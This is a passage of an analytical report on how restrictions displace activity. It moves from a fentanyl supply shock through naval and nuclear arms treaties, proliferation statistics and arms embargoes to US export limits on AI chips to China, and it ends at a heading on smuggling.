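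EMS1 reports that Peter Reuter, one of Vangelov's co-authors, doubts that demand for fentanyl fell much, because its price did not go down. But the price can stay the same if supply and demand fall together, so a stable price doesn't rule out a fall in the number of users. And if the price per gram of powder stayed the same, the fentanyl in it became much more expensive. By the DEA's purity figures, the same money would have bought less than half as much fentanyl in September 2024 as it had eleven months earlier.

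Filter makes a related objection that weaker powder does not necessarily mean dealers sold fewer bags. This matters for counting bags sold but less for deaths, because users took in less fentanyl unless they bought more powder to compensate.

A supply shock probably explains part of the decline, especially the steep fall across all four regions after October 2023, but it can't easily explain the earlier declines in the Midwest and Northeast. Nobody has convincingly shown how much of the total decline the supply shock caused.

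### Whether newer opioids filled the gap

After the OxyContin reformulation, many users moved to a more dangerous drug, consistent with the iron law of prohibition. In the case Vangelov and colleagues studied, the obvious candidates for a similar switch were nitazenes, a family of potent synthetic opioids made from different ingredients. The Cato Institute criticises the paper for not considering this switch. It notes that nitazenes are turning up more often in toxicology reports, but gives no figures for how common they are.

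The total number of overdose deaths is more informative here because it includes deaths from every drug. The Manhattan Institute puts the American total at almost 113,000 in the year to August 2023 and about 73,000 in the year to August 2025. If nitazenes had replaced the missing fentanyl at equal or greater risk, the total could not have fallen by 35 percent unless something else was saving many lives. Nitazenes may still spread later, and a local outbreak would not show up in a national total.

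Suppliers also made some other substitutions. In Canada, dealers began to replace fentanyl with close chemical relatives, which Petrova describes as typical when the main drug is scarce. In parts of the United States, suppliers mixed fentanyl with sedatives. Dasgupta and colleagues cite evidence that one of these, xylazine, is associated with less severe overdoses and leads some users to take less. The risk ratio of that substitution may therefore have been below 1 for deaths, but that ratio leaves out other harms. Filter reports that medetomidine, another sedative, has made overdoses more complicated to treat.

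### Why some shortages lasted longer

The 1995 methamphetamine shortage was severe but brief because producers found other ingredients within months. The 2019 fentanyl ban permanently changed where the drug was made, but the ingredients remained available and the supply to users kept growing. The restriction on the old OxyContin pill held because nobody could legally make it, but users could switch to heroin. A restriction's duration is therefore a poor predictor of how long its benefits last.

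A heroin shortage in Australia reduced harm for much longer. It began around 2000, after police closed a major supply route, and opioid overdose deaths fell by 60 percent. The New Republic credits the country's unusual geography, which let police cut off supply far more effectively than American police ever had. Some substitution still occurred. Reuter told Filter that methamphetamine use rose immediately afterward, but that a fair reading of the evidence would show substantial benefits overall.

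The 2023 fentanyl shortage is harder to explain. Midgette and Reuter (2024) list the many substitute ingredients among the reasons synthetic drugs are hard to control, and India is one possible alternative source. On that reasoning, the shortage should have ended quickly. Yet the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* notes that the decline in deaths has already lasted longer than many experts would have expected. The Partnership to End Addiction says the researchers cannot explain why the effect has not worn off.

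The supply-shock explanation and its rivals may both be partly right. After the methamphetamine and OxyContin restrictions, most users still wanted the drug or something like it, and somebody soon supplied them. But if the number of fentanyl users was already shrinking when the ingredients became scarce, traffickers stood to earn less from finding new suppliers, and the shortage could last longer.

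## Case histories of weapons treaties

Governments that accept a limit on one weapon can spend the money on another. Historians can usually trace this substitution in some detail through budgets and building programmes, but they have much more trouble working out what states would have built without the treaty.

### Battleships and cruisers

In February 1922 the five leading naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), contains these limits:

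| Type of ship | Total tonnage | Largest ship | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 each, 81,000, and 60,000 each | 27,000 tons, with an exception for two ships of up to 33,000 | 8 inches |
| Other warships | No limit | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

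The terms in the last row limited the size of cruisers but not their number. Cruisers are smaller, faster ships that scout for the battle fleet and attack or protect merchant shipping. Navies soon treated the upper limit as the standard size. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) argues that European navies had learned nothing in the First World War that justified a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, yet after 1922 no navy could do without one. Britain had long trade routes to patrol and needed many ships more than large ones. But between 1918 and July 1930 it laid down no cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less, according to an answer in Hansard (1930), the record of British parliamentary debates.

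President Coolidge warned Congress in February 1927 that competition stifled in battleships would sooner or later appear in the classes of ship that had no limits, though it had not yet begun (Office of the Historian, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Herrick)*). A conference in Geneva that summer tried and failed to extend the limits. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) reports that the British asked for 70 to 75 cruisers, about 600,000 tons, which was twice what the American navy had recommended. After the talks broke down, the United States expanded its programme, and by February 1929 it had built, started or authorised 23 heavy cruisers.

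The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed most of the gap by capping heavy cruisers, defined as those with guns above 6.1 inches, and setting separate tonnage limits for lighter cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The table compares Braisted's figures for 1927 with the limits in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

| Country | Heavy cruisers in 1927 | Limit from 1930 |
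|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 authorised, of which 2 laid down | 18 ships, 180,000 tons |
| Britain | 13 building | 15 ships, 146,800 tons |
| Japan | 8 building or projected | 12 ships, 108,400 tons |

According to an April 1930 ministerial statement in the newspaper archive Papers Past, Britain gave up three planned heavy cruisers, and the United States agreed to complete no more than 15 of its 23 before 1936.

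Whether this was a reduction depends on what it is compared with. In another exchange in Hansard (1930), the MP Joseph Kenworthy pointed out that all three cruiser fleets could now grow. Counting both kinds of cruiser, Britain could add 4 percent to the tonnage it had already built and Japan 25 percent, while the United States could more than triple its tonnage. The minister replied that Kenworthy had ignored the ships under construction and the programmes that would have continued without a treaty. Both comparisons were correct, but the minister's is the relevant one for displacement.

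The leakage rate can be roughly estimated here. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on weapons policy, puts the capital ships given up in 1922 at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. The heavy cruisers allowed in 1930 equal about a quarter of their combined tonnage, and adding all the permitted carriers raises the figure to 44 percent. These percentages could overstate leakage, because navies would have built some cruisers and carriers anyway. They could also understate it, because the tonnage given up included old ships near the end of their lives and new ones that governments might never have paid for.

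Substitution continued on a smaller scale after 1930. With the number of heavy cruisers capped, the United States and Japan designed large "light" cruisers that carried fifteen guns of about 6 inches. Japan later rearmed some of its ships with 8-inch guns. Japan had also used a gap in the Washington definition of an aircraft carrier, which covered only ships above 10,000 tons, to lay down the smaller *Ryūjō* in 1929. The London negotiators changed the definition to cover carriers of any size.

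Carriers were the most important substitute in the long run. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, explain that navies had nearly filled their battleship allowance but hardly touched their carrier allowance, so they converted unfinished hulls that they would otherwise have scrapped. *Akagi* and *Kaga*, two of the Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor, were converted from capital ships in this way. Judged by what carriers did in the Second World War, the risk ratio of this substitution was well above 1. But aircraft were improving quickly regardless of the treaty, and navies would surely have built carriers eventually.

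The Naval Institute article argues that the new cruisers raised naval spending "all along the line", but the likely alternative was the race that the treaty stopped. The same article describes Britain, the United States and Japan building or planning huge battlecruisers at a cost out of proportion to their national budgets. It also acknowledges that treaty cruisers were mainly defensive, and used up tonnage that could have gone into ships better suited to raiding commerce. Gessert and Cover (1976), in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, a study for the US arms control agency, rank the naval limits among the most successful of their kind between 1899 and 1963. That ranking seems fair for the 1920s, but the limits didn't survive Japan's decision in 1934 to leave the system, and by 1938 the major navies were building beyond them.

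### Missile launchers and warheads

Fifty years after the Washington treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar choice about what to count. Their first strategic arms agreements, SALT I, included a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and 656 in submarines. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 on land and a growing number at sea. Neither government accepted limits on missile accuracy or the number of warheads each missile could carry.

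Both sides then multiplied their warheads. At the start of 1970, each American missile could attack one target, so the 1,710 launchers carried about 1,700 separately aimed warheads. By the late 1970s, 550 of the land-based missiles carried three warheads each and 496 of the submarine missiles carried about ten. Including the older missiles, the same number of launchers now carried roughly 7,000 warheads. Soviet missile warheads rose from about 2,000 in 1972 to more than 6,000 in the early 1980s.

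More warheads per missile can make a crisis more dangerous even if the number of missiles stays the same. Suppose that each side has 100 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker would need 200 missiles to destroy the other side's 100, which is twice as many as it has. If each carries ten, 20 missiles are enough and the attacker has 80 left. Both sides then have a reason to fire before they lose their own missiles. Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, had roughly this concern when he complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued about numbers of weapons and neglected the race in technology (Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*).

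It is much less clear that the SALT I freeze caused the growth in warheads. The United States began deploying multiple warheads in 1970, two years before SALT I, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, so much of the growth in the 1970s was already planned. The freeze probably made extra warheads more attractive, since they were now the main way to expand a missile force, but nobody can separate that effect from the effect of existing plans.

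It is even harder to judge what the Soviet Union would have built without SALT I. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, argue that Soviet building did not depend on American restraint. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Their institute favours nuclear modernisation, and many of their witnesses are former officials who ran such programmes. But they also cite a 1995 Pentagon-commissioned study which found that the Soviet defence industry's need for steady production drove much of the build-up in numbers. If so, the Soviet Union would have added the warheads even without SALT I, and probably more launchers too, so the freeze did some good.

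Negotiators limited warheads too, in the 1991 START I treaty. That step took nineteen years, compared with eight for the equivalent limit on cruisers.

The naval treaties limited tonnage and gun size, and SALT I limited the number of launchers. In each case, countries shifted their efforts to whatever the treaty did not limit. A legal threshold for AI training compute would probably have the same effect.

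### Nuclear tests after 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty led to more substitution than either of these agreements, but that substitution did far less harm. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. They could still test underground.

By the end of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had carried out about 590 nuclear tests, more than three quarters of them in the atmosphere, underwater or in space, where that year's Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited testing. From 1964 until they stopped testing in the early 1990s, they carried out about 1,200, all underground. The average rose from 31 tests a year to 41.

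These averages suggest a leakage rate above 1, but the result depends on the baseline. In 1962 the three countries carried out about 175 tests, more than in any year after the treaty. That year was unusual because the Soviet Union and the United States had recently ended a three-year pause in testing. If the baseline were the 1962 pace instead of the average since 1945, leakage would be well below 1.

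Fallout declined under either assumption. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from nuclear tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and later fell to about 0.005. Some of this decline came from radioactive decay after the very large explosions of 1961 and 1962. The dose fell even though France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. An underground test usually releases very little radioactivity into the air, so the risk ratio for fallout was close to zero, and even a leakage rate of 2 would have left people much better off.

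For weapons development, the ratio was much closer to 1, because engineers could learn most of what they needed from underground tests. US defense secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty could even increase American superiority, since the United States was better at underground testing. The treaty therefore did little to slow the superpowers' arms race.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty may have done more to keep other countries out of the nuclear arms race than to slow it. Cameron argues that one of the superpowers' main aims was to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. The ban on atmospheric tests made it much harder for any country that signed to develop a first bomb. The number of tests alone does not capture this benefit or the reduction in fallout.

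### Secret work on banned weapons

In all these cases, states mostly moved into activities that a treaty allowed. States can also continue a banned activity where inspectors will not find it. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and required it to give up tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. During the 1920s, the German army secretly arranged to train pilots and tank crews and test chemical weapons in the Soviet Union, while German submarine designers worked through a Dutch company.

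This is displacement in place, almost exactly as criminologists define it, but the amounts were small. The Soviet flying school trained only a couple of hundred German airmen in about eight years. A leakage rate based on the number of aircraft or tanks would be close to zero. But Germany also kept expertise, which a count of weapons would have missed and which helped it rearm quickly after 1933. Even so, Germany would presumably have been better armed in 1933 if it had been free to build tanks and aircraft at home throughout the 1920s.

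Germany also exploited what Versailles openly allowed. The treaty limited its new armoured ships to 10,000 tons, and Germany designed the *Deutschland* around that limit, with 11-inch guns. According to the 1931 Naval Institute article, it was possibly the only ship, apart from the world's seven battlecruisers, that could counter a treaty cruiser.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is a more worrying case. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) banned their development, production and stockpiling but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed, then greatly expanded its programme under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

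The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme, and advances in genetics gave it a reason to expand whatever the Americans did, so the expansion is not a clear case of work moving from a country that stopped to one that carried on. The convention may have made the expansion more attractive by offering a lead over rivals who had given up. It also ended or prevented work in other countries, a benefit that the Soviet violation did not cancel. Without the convention, the Soviet programme might have been smaller, but it would probably have had open competitors.

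### Why the limit on missile defences held

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed together with the SALT I freeze, restricted systems for shooting down incoming missiles. It allowed each side two defended sites, later reduced to one, and lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Soviet Union built one large radar in breach of it, but neither country built a nationwide defence.

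The historian John Maurer reconstructs the American side of the missile defence negotiations in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). In 1969 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted a dozen missile defence sites across the United States. The Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and the vice president had to break the tie. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that they would not get the full system soon, so they began to support a strict limit that would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress would pay for at home. Diplomats who thought missile defences were dangerous in themselves also wanted a low limit. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea at once.

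Laird and Packard soon regretted this. When it seemed Congress might fund more sites, they pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site, and the American negotiators then proposed two to one. The Soviet Union insisted on equal numbers and got them.

Low demand is therefore a large part of why the limit held. The United States shut down its only site in 1976, within months of completing it, although the treaty allowed it to keep the site running. Secret construction was also difficult, because a missile defence needs large radars that take years to build and that satellites can photograph. And the treaty let both sides test at agreed ranges and research more exotic systems, so people who still believed in the technology could keep working on it. Stricter negotiators had wanted to ban testing as well, because a complete ban would have been easier to verify, but Laird and Packard preferred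 to accept a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep the option of building later.

Some substitution may still have taken place. A country that cannot shoot down enemy missiles in flight can try to destroy them on the ground with accurate multiple warheads, and SALT I did not limit accuracy. But the United States was already working on accuracy, so the ABM Treaty was at most one of several reasons for that work.

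The 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently has also held so far, and no army has made them a standard weapon. Armies had hardly begun to deploy them, so few officers or companies stood to lose much, and soldiers had other ways of disabling an enemy. The agreement also does not prohibit lasers that dazzle people temporarily. If armies use those instead, the risk ratio is well below 1.

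### When substitution is the purpose

Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, argues that American leaders often wanted treaties to cause substitution, which has so far appeared in this section as a failure or side effect. From the 1970s, they believed that the United States led in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing, while the Soviet Union was better at building large numbers of big missiles. They therefore expected limits on numbers and size to push the rivalry towards quality, where they thought the United States would win.

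Maurer's best evidence is a private conversation about SALT I in which Laird told President Nixon that the United States could "still keep ahead" by making its missiles more accurate, at a very small price. Laird's public testimony that the ABM Treaty left room for a vigorous research programme is weaker evidence, because he was trying to persuade sceptical senators and had a strong reason to stress what the treaty allowed.

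Later treaties fit the pattern. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated land-based missiles in the range it covered but did not restrict missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The United States, which had the stronger navy and air force, made rapid progress on those. START I required the Soviet Union to dismantle half of its heaviest missiles, a class the United States did not have.

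The plan did not always work. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so for a time the Soviet Union exploited what SALT I left unrestricted as effectively as the United States did. A government that expects to benefit from substitution can misjudge which side will be better at it.

Cameron accepts that the United States kept looking for an edge but attributes this partly to its allies' needs. Improvements in American weapons reassured countries such as West Germany that the United States could still defend them, which gave them less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. On this view, some of the substitution that made the superpower rivalry more dangerous also helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The two explanations are compatible because the United States could use the same missiles to seek an edge over its rival and to reassure its allies.

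If Maurer is right, a treaty sometimes exists because of its loopholes, since each side may sign expecting to do well in whatever the treaty leaves unrestricted. In 1922 the United States got a 10-to-6 advantage over Japan in battleship tonnage, and Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. Perhaps no country would have signed a treaty that left no room for substitution.

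### The limits of case histories

Case histories are good for showing how substitution happened. Documents show that American officials wanted to keep testing missile defences, and building programmes show that navies built more cruisers after 1922. Case histories are much less useful for estimating how often substitution happens or how large it usually is.

There are only a few major weapons treaties, and historians write most about the famous ones. Some are famous because of a loophole or a violation, while limits that worked without incident get less attention. States also choose which treaties to sign. Critics whom Maurer cites argue that negotiations merely confirm the existing balance of forces. This is partly true of the ABM Treaty, because Congress had already blocked the larger American system. A limit that nobody wanted to exceed will lead to little substitution, but a limit on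 something states badly want may not work as well.

The most serious problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened without these treaties. Criminologists can compare treated streets with untreated ones, but historians have no comparison case in which the Washington conference failed. So every verdict here on whether a treaty left the world worse off depends on a guess about what governments would otherwise have built. The guess is fairly safe for fallout, where the physical effect was large and the substitute was clean. For SALT I, historians could agree on every warhead count and still disagree about whether the freeze helped. Maurer also warns that Soviet records are too sparse to judge confidently whether particular agreements succeeded.

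## Statistical studies of weapons controls

Historians write about signed treaties and secret programmes that were discovered. A dataset covering every country in every year also includes governments that never sought a forbidden weapon, and a successful control should increase their number. But researchers must reduce each country to a few crude measurements, and governments often hide whether they want the weapon, which is the most important thing to measure.

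### Whether chemical weapons replace the bomb

In the 1980s, American officials called chemical and biological weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb". If they were right, a control that keeps nuclear weapons from a country could push it towards nerve gas or anthrax. In *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014), Horowitz and Narang tested this idea with data on nearly every country from 1945 to 2000. They recorded when each country pursued or possessed each type of weapon, then estimated the chance that a country without a programme would start one in a given year. They reported the results as hazard ratios, where 2 means the chance doubles and 1 means no difference.

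One study found that countries seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were much more likely to seek the other types too, which makes the weapons complements at that stage. Once a country had nuclear weapons, however, its chance of starting a chemical or biological programme was close to zero. Some nuclear-armed countries gave up their chemical or biological weapons.

Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, repeated the analysis with the same method but new data on chemical and biological programmes. The table shows the hazard ratios from both analyses, before adding controls for wealth, alliances and other factors.

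| Programme started | Country already | Horowitz and Narang | Poor Toulabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | pursues chemical weapons | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Chemical | pursues nuclear weapons | 8.0 | 3.1 (not significant) |
| Chemical | has nuclear weapons | almost 0 | 2.4 (not significant) |
| Biological | has nuclear weapons | almost 0 | 0.8 (not significant) |

The apparent effect of having nuclear weapons disappears. Poor Toulabi explains that in the original data, every nuclear-armed country already had chemical weapons when it got the bomb. These countries could not start a chemical programme for the first time, so the near-zero ratio cannot show whether the bomb had satisfied their demand.

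The two datasets also differ on which countries had programmes. Horowitz and Narang list 33 countries as pursuing chemical weapons, and Poor Toulabi removes 20 of them. Many of the original entries trace back to US government allegations that other publications repeated. Such allegations can be badly wrong. After Libya opened its weapons programmes to British and American experts in 2003, they found that a long-suspected biological programme had never existed. But a stricter standard of evidence will miss some real programmes, because states can hide even very large ones for years, as the Soviet Union did. In the original data, only six countries pursued nuclear and chemical weapons at the same time, so reclassifying one or two could change the result.

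Countries that seek or have chemical weapons are more likely to start a nuclear programme, a finding that holds in both versions. The simplest explanation is that a threatened government wants every weapon it can get. The finding doesn't rule out substitution, because neither analysis tests what happens to chemical programmes when nuclear controls tighten. Both include membership of the nuclear treaty only when predicting nuclear programmes.

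Some individual cases fit the idea of substitution and others don't. Iraqi officials described their biological programme as a stopgap because a nuclear weapon would take so long to develop, and the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because its nuclear weapons were enough for deterrence. South Africa and Rhodesia, however, wanted poisons for assassinations and for fighting guerrillas, purposes for which nuclear weapons are unsuitable.

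### Selection effects and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. Its record appears impressive. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years, and that no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to its inspections.

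A government that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up little by signing a treaty against them. Comparing members with non-members may therefore show only which governments chose to join, a problem called a selection effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 want nuclear weapons and start a programme whether or not they join the treaty. If 76 of the 80 uninterested countries join, along with 4 of the 20 interested ones, then 4 of the 80 members have programmes (5 percent), compared with 16 of the 20 non-members (80 percent), and the treaty appears extremely effective even though it changed nobody's behaviour.

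Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They reviewed 13 earlier statistical studies, of which six had linked NPT membership to less proliferation and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship. They then estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, based on its measurable characteristics, and compared members with non-members that looked very similar. In the imaginary example, a perfect version of this method would compare the four interested members with the 16 interested non-members. All of them have programmes, so the false effect would disappear.

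A large effect remained in the real data. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports an estimated 1.14 percent chance that an NPT member pursues nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 percent for a non-member, which makes members about a sixth as likely to do so.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's weakest assumption is that a country's measurable characteristics show how much its government wants nuclear weapons. A government that wants them has strong reasons to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this problem, but calculate that hidden differences between countries would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far, and thinks a definitive one may be impossible because nobody can assign treaty membership at random.

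In Horowitz and Narang's figures, which do not correct for who was likely to join, members were about a fifth as likely as non-members to start a nuclear programme. If measurable differences between joiners and non-joiners explained most of that gap, matching should have shrunk it, but Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched estimate is slightly larger. This is only mild support for the treaty, because the two studies measure different things and hidden motives could still bias both.

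A treaty can still be useful to its willing members despite selection. If a government signs sincerely and a later one regrets it, the new leaders would have to expel the inspectors, which would alert every country that might try to stop them. Kaplow (2015) adds that institutions that only sort countries by their preferences can still matter, because several of them together reveal information about a government's intentions. A country that is confident its neighbour doesn't want the bomb has less reason to build one.

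### Sanctions that governments never had to impose

Selection can also hide a real effect, as well as create a false one. Suppose the United States credibly threatens sanctions against any of the same 20 countries that tries to build the bomb. Fifteen depend heavily on American trade or protection, so they give up. The other five go ahead, and continue even after sanctions are imposed. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find that they failed in all five cases, although the threat prevented 15 of the 20 programmes.

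Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of American sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes after the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat credible. Miller analysed countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American sanctions episodes, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. Sanctions did not stop programmes that were already running. In Miller's account, only insulated, inward-looking governments with less to lose still pursued nuclear weapons, which is why the sanctions that the United States did impose had such a poor record.

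The rule about running programmes has exceptions. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller concludes from case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan that a threat of sanctions can stop a running programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

The argument is weakest on timing. Contributors to a roundtable on Miller's later book, published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, point out that in the same years the Soviet Union was cooperating against proliferation and supplier countries were coordinating their nuclear exports. Bell (2023) counts sanctions as only one of several American tools, alongside pressure through civilian nuclear energy and work with the Soviet Union to build the treaty system. Dependence on the United States is also an ambiguous measure, because a country that relies on American protection has more to lose from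 sanctions but also less need for a bomb, and the statistics can't easily separate these two effects.

Even if Miller is right, the deterrent might weaken. Governments will refrain only if they expect to be better off, and CNAS (2019), another Washington think tank, argues that the United States has repeatedly punished adversaries that limited their nuclear programmes, including Libya and Iran.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in that few countries or companies can build it, but it is also a commercial product. Commerce has helped nuclear controls. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that countries with civilian nuclear power are no more likely to seek nuclear weapons, because their power programmes attract monitoring and give them more to lose from sanctions. AI companies that depend on foreign chips and customers are similarly exposed. However,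 a government can sell a power reactor without selling a bomb, whereas the AI model that customers pay for may be the same one that regulators consider dangerous. Restricting that model costs its maker revenue and gives competitors a chance to win it.

### What arms embargoes do to weapons sales

An arms embargo is a closer test of displacement, because the buyer still wants weapons and can look for another seller. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes* (Michael Brzoska, 2008) examines 74 embargoes between 1990 and 2005. They seldom changed the target's policies but more often changed its arms imports. Embargoes imposed by many countries worked better than those imposed by one. The leakage formula also predicts this, because each supplier that joins reduces the share of output outside the embargo.

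Governments that impose embargoes also seem to respect them more than critics assume. Jennifer Erickson (2013), in *Stopping the Legal Flow of Weapons*, studied exports between 1981 and 2004 and found that embargoes generally reduced recorded sales by the countries bound by them. But official data leave out smuggling, and governments may impose embargoes mainly on countries they were losing interest in supplying, which is another selection effect. A fall in sales by the participating countries also does not show how much others sold instead.

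In some cases the replacement is well known. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States and European governments stopped selling weapons to China, and Russia became its main foreign supplier during the 1990s. South Africa responded to the UN's mandatory embargo of 1977 largely by expanding its own arms industry. To prevent that substitution, even an embargo that covered every foreign seller would have had to include machinery, components and expertise as well as weapons.

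*Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (2010), by Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara, uses arms companies' share prices to look for illegal sales. When fighting suddenly worsens in a country under embargo, a company that obeys the embargo gains nothing and may lose, because legal sales will take longer to resume. But demand rises for a company that secretly sells there, so its share price should rise if investors know about the sales.

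Share prices showed no significant reaction across all the companies together, but they rose clearly for companies based in countries where illegal sales were likely to have milder legal and reputational consequences. Weak enforcement at home therefore seems to predict violations. The method depends on investors knowing what regulators don't. It also covers only companies with publicly traded shares, so it misses private brokers and state arsenals, two obvious sources of smuggled weapons.

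Whether a change of supplier matters depends on the risk ratio as well as the quantity of weapons. In *Conflict in Context*, David Kinsella (1994) used yearly data from the Cold War to test whether changes in American and Soviet arms deliveries to rival states preceded changes in conflict. Soviet weapons for Egypt and Syria tended to make conflict in the Middle East worse, while American weapons for Israel had no comparable effect. The same quantity of weapons can apparently have different effects depending on who supplies them and who receives them. But a supplier that expects a war may send weapons in advance, which in yearly data would look as though the weapons had caused the war.

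### Why agreements are rare

Most rivals never reach an agreement that researchers could evaluate. *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind* (Bonin, 2016) contrasts the long series of treaties between Washington and Moscow with other nuclear rivalries. The United States and China had held very few official discussions about limiting nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan had agreed on some confidence-building measures while continuing to enlarge and improve their arsenals.

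Arms control is rare, even though two rivals that cut their forces equally could keep the same balance of power and save money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) explains this with a trade-off over monitoring. Each side would gain by cheating if nobody noticed, so neither will accept limits without a way to check the other's compliance. But the checks can reveal where the other side's weapons are and how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would reveal cheating without leaving the inspected country vulnerable to attack. Otherwise, both sides keep arming, even though both would prefer a limit they could safely verify.

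Suppose two countries each agree to keep no more than 50 mobile missile launchers. If inspectors visit only the bases that the host country chooses, they can't rule out a hidden fifty-first launcher. If they track every launcher constantly, they can be much more confident, but an attacker with the same information could destroy all 50 in a surprise strike.

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three histories: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The estimate shows the cases are important, but it doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

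Iraq is an especially clear example. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed UN weapons inspectors for years, which many foreign officials took as proof of hidden weapons. Yet a US government report later concluded that Iraq had ended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes about a decade before the 2003 invasion, as Poor Toulabi recounts. Iraq still had secrets about Saddam's security to hide. American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the services that protected him, so full access could have helped his enemies to kill or overthrow him.

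The trade-off is probably not the only obstacle. Bonin argues that agreement also depends on how hostile the rivals are and whether they think about nuclear weapons in similar ways. A country that is far behind may not want an agreement that keeps it behind.

If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments will mostly sign limits on things outsiders can count at a distance, such as battleships, missile silos and nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. This would help explain why SALT I limited launchers but not warheads. American satellites could count Soviet silos but not the warheads inside each missile.

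## What limits on AI chips have displaced

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. No other restriction on an input to frontier AI has lasted as long, and buyers and sellers have had more than four years to find ways around it. They have mainly done so by smuggling chips, renting computers in other countries, making chips in China, and training models with less compute.

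### Four years of changing rules

The first rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, slowed the connections on its best chips and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the government dropped the connection test, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a much lower computing speed.

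| Date | Change in US policy | Nvidia's best AI chip for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on computing speed and connection speed | A800, later H800 |
| October 2023 | Connection speed no longer matters | H20 |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | None |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20, and later asks for 15 percent of the revenue | H20 |
| December 2025 | President Trump approves the H200 | H200, once licensed |

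The H200 has more than six times the listed computing speed of the H20. TBPN Digest's *Operation Gatekeeper* (2025) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best chip and reports a 25 percent charge on its sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licence applications for the H200 case by case.

Other rules restricted chipmaking machinery and, from December 2024, the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, partly to prevent resale to China. The Trump administration withdrew them in May, before companies had to comply.

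These reversals make it hard to tell which rule caused which outcome. Chips that Chinese companies bought legally in 2023 were still training models in 2025. If smuggling fell after the H200 decision, the cause could be better enforcement or that buyers had a legal alternative.

### Smuggling

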